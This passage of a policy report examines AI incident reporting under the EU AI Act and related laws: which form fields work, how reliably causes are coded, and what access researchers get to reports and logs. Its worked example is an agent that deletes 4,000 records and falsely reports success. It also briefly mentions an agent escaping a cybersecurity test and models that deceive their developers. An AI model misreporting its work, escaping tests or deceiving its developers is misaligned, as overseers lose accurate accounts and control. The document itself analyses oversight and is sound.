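The shop probably would not have to report under the AI Act, because its agent is unlikely to be a high-risk system and caused none of the listed harms. Even for critical infrastructure, the European Commission's draft guidance treats the loss of essential records as irreversible only if nobody can reliably restore them. A working backup can therefore keep an event out of the official data, even though the agent is no safer.

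A similar near miss could enter the data in one way. The draft guidance tells a company running a high-risk system in critical infrastructure to send an initial report if it does not know within two days whether a disruption is irreversible. If the backup then works, the company can close the case on the high-risk template as "Final (Non-reportable incident)" and explain why. Authorities should keep these closed reports.

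The table shows what each form would preserve if the shop filled it in anyway.

| Form | Behaviour | Cause | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| High-risk template | The deletion; the false success message only if the shop mentions it | Free text | Up to 4,000 users affected; probably "All other reportable incidents" |
| General-purpose template | The chain of events and the model's outputs, including the false message | Inputs, contributing factors and failed safeguards | A description of the harm |
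| OECD framework | Free text, plus the chatbot's task and level of autonomy | "Direct cause", "human error" or both | "Hazard", or "incident" if 40 minutes without records counts as harm |
| Sidhu and colleagues' template | What the agent observably did, and the tools it could use | Suspected factors, such as the model or its deployment | Types of harm; known or estimated numbers of people |
| Kumar and colleagues' registry | The agent acted, with no attacker involved | The trigger and the safeguards | Harm realised or not |

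For safety researchers, the false success message is probably the most important part of the event, because an agent that deletes too much and reports the error is much easier to supervise than one that reports success. The high-risk template has a single box for what went wrong, the effects and the likely cause. The shop could truthfully write there that a configuration error deleted 4,000 records and that staff restored them, and the data would then omit the false message. The general-purpose template is more likely to capture it because it asks for the model's relevant outputs.

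Severity is also hard to code. Two people could reasonably disagree about whether 40 minutes without records was a harm, and the OECD's form lets one person select several levels of severity. In the MIT AI Risk Initiative's pilot study, two reviewers agreed on severity only slightly more often than they would have by chance. It would be safer to ask how many records the agent deleted, how long they were gone, and what prevented a permanent loss. Researchers could then use these facts to rate every report on the same severity scale.

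### Why cause is the hardest field

One event can have several causes, and different people will pick different ones. The shop might call the deletion a system failure, because the agent did far more than the customer asked. The agent's developer might call it human error, because the shop gave the agent permission to delete records in bulk. If the customer had hidden instructions in the message, it would also be misuse.

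The OECD's categories do not settle such disagreements. In one OECD example, a doctor accepts a diagnostic tool's wrong suggestion, and the OECD classifies this as overreliance. But the suggestion is also an erroneous output, which meets the definition of a direct cause. In another example, the OECD classifies training a model on flawed data as human error. Since a model's behaviour depends on its training, a submitter could describe many AI failures that way.

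Submitters can select every category that applies, but two people may still select different sets for the same incident. Overreliance also shares a category with intentional misuse, so a researcher who counted the category without reading the accompanying text would group doctors who trusted an AI system too much with criminals who misused one.

Companies also have a reason to blame users, because the Commission's draft guidance exempts incidents caused by users' unexpected errors. Human error could then look rarer in the official data than it is.

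Even people without such an interest find it hard to assign causes. Kumar and colleagues marked the AI system's causal role as debatable in 113 of their 487 records, or 23%. By their labels, 33% of the events in which an agent acted led to real harm, but that share could range from 27% to 42% depending on how they resolved the debatable cases.

In *Safe by Benchmark, Unsafe in Practice*, two coders independently classified 150 incidents involving children. Their agreement was acceptable for the type of harm but only moderate for how the system failed.

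It is also hard to tell from a log why a model failed. The shop's log might show that the database returned "4,000 records deleted" and that the agent then reported success, but it would not show whether the model overlooked the number, misunderstood it or misrepresented it. The engineers could rerun the task with the number in the first line of the database's reply. If the false reports stopped, the model had probably overlooked it. The OECD's form has an optional field for steps to reproduce an incident, and the high-risk template should have one too.

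People who label incidents can agree on causes when the categories are narrow and the rules are clear. *Enhancing reliability in AI inference services* (2025) classified 156 failures of services that run AI models. Two raters tried out a rulebook on about a fifth of the incidents and refined it where they disagreed, then five engineers labelled the incidents. When the researchers had 31 incidents labelled again, the two sets of labels matched about 90% of the time. Corrected for chance, agreement was 0.89 on a scale where 1 is perfect (confidence interval 0.75 to 1.00).

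That study had only four categories, such as infrastructure failures and wrong model configuration, and none required judging why a model took an action. Agreement also does not prove that the labels are correct, because two engineers can make the same mistake. But the method would suit an AI regulator, which could test its categories on a few dozen reports before making them compulsory.

### Staged reports and later recoding

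In a staged system, the shop could report the deletion, the false message and the restored backup on the first day, and mark the cause as "unknown". A compulsory cause field without that option would force the shop to guess, and the guess might stay in the statistics. The final report could list several contributing factors, with the evidence for each and the company's confidence in it.

The high-risk template supports this well by having companies mark each report as initial, follow-up or final and give the expected date of the next one. Providers of general-purpose models can leave the root cause analysis out of the initial report, but act legal notes that their template has no field for a report's stage. The AI Office could work out the order from the submission dates, but adding the field would be simpler.

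Later recoding, in which researchers reclassify old reports using better categories, works only if the reports preserve the underlying facts. If the shop had only ticked "model error", researchers could not later decide whether to count the case as a misreading or as deception. They would need the database's reply and the agent's message.

An authority could have two people independently recode a random sample of reports each year and publish how often they agree on each field. They should not see the original labels, because they may just confirm them. Researchers would then know which fields they can safely count. If the categories change, the authority could code one year's reports under both versions to show how much of any trend comes from the change.

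### The smallest useful set of fields

Twelve fields would probably be enough for a common core. The table lists each field, the tests of usable data it mainly serves, and whether the Commission's templates already include it.

| Field | Main test | High-risk template | General-purpose template |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident number and stage of the report | Linkage | Yes | No stage |
| Dates of the event, its detection and the report | Timeliness | Yes | Partly: start and end of the event |
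| AI system, underlying model and versions | Detail | Partly: no underlying model | Partly: model |
| What the system did, and what it told people it had done | Detail | Partly: general description | Yes |
| Autonomy, tools and human checks | Detail | No | No separate item |
| Harm that occurred, and number of people affected | Consistent threshold | Partly: users only | Partly: affected group |
| Harm that was avoided, and what prevented it | Coverage | No | Partly: related near misses |
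| Suspected causes, with evidence and confidence | Detail | Partly: free text | Partly: no confidence rating |
| Amount of use in a stated period | Denominator | No | No |
| Where the logs are, and when the company will delete them | Detail, access | No | Partly: available evidence |
| Reference numbers of other reports on the event | Linkage | Partly: authority and law, no number | No |
| Summary that the authority may publish | Access | No | No |

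Some of these fields need only a few words. The shop could write that its agent acted without approval, had permission to delete records in bulk and handled 20,000 conversations that month. It could also give the date its logs will be deleted, so that an investigator could ask for them before then.

Companies decide whether to report an incident before they fill in the form, so the form cannot make them all apply the same threshold for reporting. If the form asked for facts about the harm, researchers could at least apply one threshold to every report and discard the cases below it. A near-miss field would stay mostly empty unless companies were required to report near misses or had a safe way to do so voluntarily.

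An average failure rate should account for the usage of every system, but a usage field on an incident form misses systems that had no incidents. If five hiring tools each score a million applications and only two have incidents, the forms would cover two million applications instead of five million, and the average failure rate would look two and a half times too high. Providers should therefore report their usage every year, even if they had no incidents.

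The Commission can still easily add most of the missing fields to the high-risk template, because companies will probably not have to use it before December 2027.

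## Who is allowed to see the reports and the logs?

Under the EU's rules, public authorities can see the incident reports and demand many of the logs, but independent researchers have no general right to either. Researchers get yearly totals under DORA and rougher totals under NIS2. The AI Act does not require anyone to publish incident figures.

### Where a report goes after filing

Suppose a hiring tool systematically rejects older applicants, and its provider reports this to the market surveillance authority. The authority must notify the Commission and, because the case concerns fundamental rights, the national bodies that protect those rights, such as an equality body. If the case concerned a large bank's credit model, the financial supervisor would receive the report and should pass anything relevant on to the European Central Bank. Reports on the most capable models go to the AI Office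 and, where appropriate, to national authorities.

DORA reports can reach more bodies. Depending on the case, the financial supervisor sends the details to the European Supervisory Authorities, the European Central Bank, the country's NIS2 authorities and the authorities responsible for winding up failing banks. The firm must also tell its clients if the incident affects their financial interests.

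Under NIS2, the national authority informs ENISA and other affected countries when an incident crosses borders. It may also inform the public, or require the company to do so, if that would help prevent or handle the incident.

| Law | What the authorities must publish | What researchers learn |
|---|---|---|
| DORA, Article 22 | A yearly report | Number and nature of major incidents, their effects, remedies and costs, without firms' names |
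| NIS2, Articles 18 and 23 | A report every two years on the state of cybersecurity | General findings, based partly on anonymised totals that countries send to ENISA every three months |
| AI Act | Nothing on incidents as such | Some enforcement decisions |

The published totals give little detail. A European report on incidents in 2024 under the first NIS directive attributed 51% to system failures and 37% to malicious actions, but Ali and Hicks note that it did not break the attacks down by type. The DORA totals cannot show how many incidents involved AI.

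The amended AI Act includes a new duty for the AI Office to publish its decisions against companies whose AI systems it supervises, according to *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a copy of the amended Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. For each decision, the office must publish the names of the parties, the main content and any penalty. These decisions could become the most detailed official accounts of AI failures, but they will provide little information about ordinary failures because they will cover only cases in which the office took formal action.

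### What the AI Act keeps confidential

The AI Act's *Article 78* requires the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps to apply the Act to respect the confidentiality of what they learn. They must protect trade secrets and source code, investigations, public and national security, legal proceedings and classified information. The purpose is "trustful and constructive cooperation" between authorities, according to the European Commission's *Recital 167*.

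Article 78 does not make every fact in a report secret. Publishing the number of incidents involving AI used in hiring, for example, would not disclose anyone's source code, and the article leaves authorities free to issue warnings. The Commission could therefore probably publish anonymised totals, and perhaps short summaries, without any change to the Act.

Article 78's limits on collecting and keeping data may be a bigger obstacle to research. Authorities may request only data that are strictly necessary for assessing risks and exercising their powers, and they must delete the data once they no longer need them for those purposes, which do not include research. An authority that obtains a hiring tool's logs may therefore have to delete them after it closes the case, even if a researcher wants to study them.

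The European Commission's *Article 74* page shows that market surveillance authorities get full access to a high-risk system's documentation and training data where they need it for their tasks. Article 78 mainly limits what they do with it afterwards. *Secrecy Without Oversight* (Gauci, 2025) argues that Article 78 obstructs regulators too, because a company can delay them just by claiming that something is a trade secret. This seems overstated given the access they have, but the Act sets no general deadline for settling disputes over secrecy. Gauci proposes giving companies 30 days to justify a claim, after which the regulator would see the material in a secure environment.

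### The public database contains systems, not incidents

Article 71 of the AI Act requires the Commission to run a public database of the high-risk systems listed in Annex III. Providers register their systems, and public bodies register their use of them. The entries must be machine-readable. The public cannot see entries on policing, migration and border control.

The database will not contain incident reports, but it should show researchers which hiring or exam-scoring systems exist and who makes them. Under the 2024 version of the Act, providers also state whether a system is still on the market or has been recalled, so researchers could look for recalled systems and investigate the reasons. The database will not show how often people use each system, so researchers cannot calculate incident rates from it.

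Market surveillance and data protection authorities will have some information on the use of one kind of system, because organisations that use AI to search recorded footage for faces must report that use to them every year. The Act does not require anyone to publish these reports.

### Who can demand the logs?

A national authority that gives reasons can demand a high-risk system's logs from the provider under Article 21, but only logs that the provider controls. If the employer holds the logs, the authority has to rely on its general powers and on the employer's duty to cooperate.

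| Who | What they can demand | Main conditions |
|---|---|---|
| Market surveillance authority | Logs, documentation and training data | A reasoned request for logs; access to the rest only as far as its tasks require |
| The same authority | Source code | Code necessary to check compliance, and other tests exhausted or insufficient |
| AI Office, for systems it supervises | The same material, plus explanations of the system | A request or a binding decision |
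| Equality bodies and similar authorities | Information that the market surveillance authority holds or can obtain | Necessary for their legal task |
| Commission, for general-purpose models | Any information needed to check compliance | A stated purpose and deadline |
| A rejected applicant | An explanation of the AI system's role in the decision | A significant adverse effect on the applicant |

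The AI Office can also order a company to keep all the data needed for an investigation. Such an order could stop the company from deleting logs after six months, but it would not recover logs already deleted.

The equality body's access matters most for discrimination. The July 2026 amendment requires the market surveillance authority to obtain information from the provider or employer for the equality body where necessary. If the documents are not enough to show whether the tool discriminates, the equality body can ask the authority to have the system tested. An academic who suspected discrimination could complain to the authority, but could not demand the logs or a test.

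### Is there any route for independent researchers?

A few researchers can get access by working for the regulator. The Commission's scientific panel can ask it to request information from a developer, and the Commission can appoint outside experts to evaluate a model. But panel members must keep what they learn confidential, so their access helps the regulator more than it helps science.

Researchers can also ask the Commission for documents under Regulation 1049/2001, the EU's freedom-of-information law. The Commission must refuse if disclosure would harm commercial interests or an investigation, unless an overriding public interest requires disclosure. A request for the number of reports is more likely to succeed than a request for the reports themselves.

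People affected by AI could request their own records under data protection law and give them to researchers. In *CK v Dun & Bradstreet Austria*, a 2025 case that Gauci discusses, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit scoring company could not use trade secrets as a blanket reason to refuse an explanation. An authority or court has to weigh the interests in each case. A researcher with data from 200 rejected applicants might find a pattern, but the volunteers would probably differ from other applicants, and few successful applicants would bother to take part.

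The Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms, handles access much better. Under its Article 40, a national authority can approve researchers to study risks that the largest platforms and search engines pose to society. The researchers must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The platform must then provide the data, unless it objects within 15 days that it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, in which case it must propose an alternative.

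Researchers could probably use Article 40 to study an AI system built into one of these platforms, if the study concerned such risks. They could not use it to study most hiring tools or an agent that a company runs privately. Adding a similar rule to the AI Act would let an authority, rather than the company, decide whether a research project justified access.

### What British researchers obtained by asking

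All notifications under Britain's version of the first NIS directive ultimately go to the intelligence agency GCHQ, which is exempt from freedom-of-information law. Ali and Hicks therefore got their British figures by asking the regulators that received the reports first. The National Cyber Security Centre, which is part of GCHQ, funded the study.

The researchers sent 22 requests between 25 and 30 September 2025, asking about incidents in 2024, and received answers by 20 November. The regulators disclosed 103 reports within the scope of the law, 30 of them about cybersecurity, but gave the researchers only counts and brief descriptions.

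| Regulator | What it disclosed | What it withheld or lacked |
|---|---|---|
| Health, England | Five ransomware attacks and a power cut | Did not hold information on how the attackers got in |
| Health, Scotland | Brief descriptions of seven cyber incidents | Nothing noted |
| Water, England and Wales | Nine reports, three about cybersecurity | Refused to give attack types, citing national security |
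| Transport | Eleven reports, three about cybersecurity | Refused to give attack types |
| Ofcom (digital infrastructure) | Two attacks that flooded services with traffic | Had the method for only one |
| Northern Ireland | 33 reports, eight about cybersecurity | Refused at first, then gave only counts and a general statement |

From these answers, the researchers learned something about the type of attack in 16 of the 30 cyber incidents. How much they learned depended on whom they asked. Health officials described ransomware attacks on hospitals, while the water regulator considered even broad categories too sensitive to disclose. Ofcom extended its response time from 20 to 40 days to consider withholding the information, and disclosed it after the researchers sent legal and technical arguments.

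The missing information on ransomware is more worrying than the refusals, because researchers can challenge a refusal but can't use a transparency law to get information the regulator never collected.

The method could work for the AI Act in countries with strong freedom-of-information laws. But a researcher might have to persuade authorities in 27 countries, which would be slow, and their answers would use different categories. Ali and Hicks recommend a single source of data instead, partly because national totals would be less likely to identify a victim than a count for one sector in one region. They also want reporting laws to include access for academic researchers. The British government's 2025 bill to widen cyber incident reporting did not settle whether researchers would get access.

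Even modest disclosures can be useful, because a researcher can measure late reporting from dates alone. An earlier request showed that the Scottish Government had received 20 reports in 2024, and that organisations had submitted 11 of them more than 72 hours after the incident.

### California and New York

Two American states have laws on reporting incidents that involve the most advanced AI models, and both laws exempt the reports from public records requests. California's SB 53 has applied since January 2026. New York's governor signed the final version of the RAISE Act in March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026).

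| | SB 53 (California) | RAISE Act (New York) |
|---|---|---|
| In force | Since 1 January 2026 | From 1 January 2027 |
| Normal deadline | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after the developer determines, or has good reason to believe, that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours |
| Public records requests | Exempt | Exempt |
| Yearly anonymised summary | From 1 January 2027 | From 1 January 2028 |

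California's law covers the theft of a model's weights or a loss of control over a model if either results in death or injury. It also covers harm from a catastrophic risk, for which LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* puts the threshold at fifty deaths or a billion dollars in damage. The Hugging Face breach injured nobody, so it would probably qualify only under the law's clause on models that deceive their developers.

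California and New York require very little detail in incident reports. California's SB 53, as published on CounselStack, requires the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a "short and plain statement" and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. New York requires the same four items, according to Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act*. The item about internal use is valuable because it is unclear whether the EU's rules cover models that a company has not released. But these four items would rarely explain why a model misbehaved, even if researchers could read them.

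California's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) can send reports to legislators, the governor and the federal government, but it may redact even these copies (CalMatters, 2025). In August 2026, Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page offered a confidential reporting portal but gave no count of reports. Neither state seems to have published a summary yet.

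California's first summary may reveal little. It must leave out anything that would compromise trade secrets, cybersecurity or public safety, and with only a few large developers, almost any detail could identify one. It will also cover only incidents the office has reviewed. The office must review developers' reports but can choose whether to review reports from the public. If the office later accepts an equivalent federal reporting rule, developers could report under that rule instead, and the state's summary might omit those incidents. New York's summary can be broader. According to IRMI's *The New York Responsible Artificial Intelligence Safety and Education (RAISE)*, it can include any information the state considers relevant to the safety of these models.

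### Could researchers see more without causing harm?

There are good reasons for some secrecy. A report on how an agent stole passwords could help others copy the attack before anyone fixes the weakness. Logs can reveal how a product works, and a hiring tool's logs contain applicants' personal data. An engineer might also leave out that the team ignored an alert if journalists could read the report.

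The last concern is the hardest to test. NASA's experience with pilots suggests that publishing reports without names does not always deter people from reporting. But people who report to NASA are also protected from penalties, unlike companies that report under the AI Act.

Each concern is a reason to restrict a particular kind of release, and several kinds are possible.

| Form of release | What a researcher could do | What would remain difficult |
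|---|---|---|
| Counts by type | Follow changes in the mix of reported failures | Check the classifications or find causes |
| Individual reports without names | Find new kinds of failure and recode suspected causes | Match reports with logs or other databases |
| Fuller reports after a delay | Compare product versions and estimate how many incidents are missing from the data | Warn people about a current danger |
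| Secure access to reports and logs | Test explanations against the logs and link several reports on one event | Let other scientists repeat the work freely |

Counts are the easiest to publish, but a detailed breakdown can leave too few reports in each category to release. Suppose authorities receive 100 reports a year. If the Commission divided them by 27 countries and the eight areas of use in Annex III, the table would have 216 cells, averaging less than half a report each. If it withheld every cell with fewer than five reports to protect companies, it would publish almost nothing. EU-wide totals would average 12.5 reports per area, so the Commission could publish most of them.

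Removing names from reports works better for hiring tools, which many companies make, than for the most capable models. Anyone who followed the news in 2026 would recognise an anonymous report about an agent that escaped a cybersecurity test and broke into a platform for sharing AI models.

Delaying access helps most with security, because companies can fix a weakness before others read about it. Ali and Hicks chose data from 2024 partly because they expected more refusals on national security grounds if they asked for newer data. A one-year delay would do little harm to a study of causes. Authorities would also need permission to keep AI Act records that long.

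Giving researchers secure access to incident reports and logs would allow the most ambitious research. Eurostat, the EU's statistical office, already lets approved researchers analyse confidential data on households and firms under strict rules. It checks their results before release when the data are most sensitive. An AI authority could do the same, but this would probably require new legislation, because the amended AI Act says the AI Office may use the information it collects about the systems it supervises only for the purposes of the Act.
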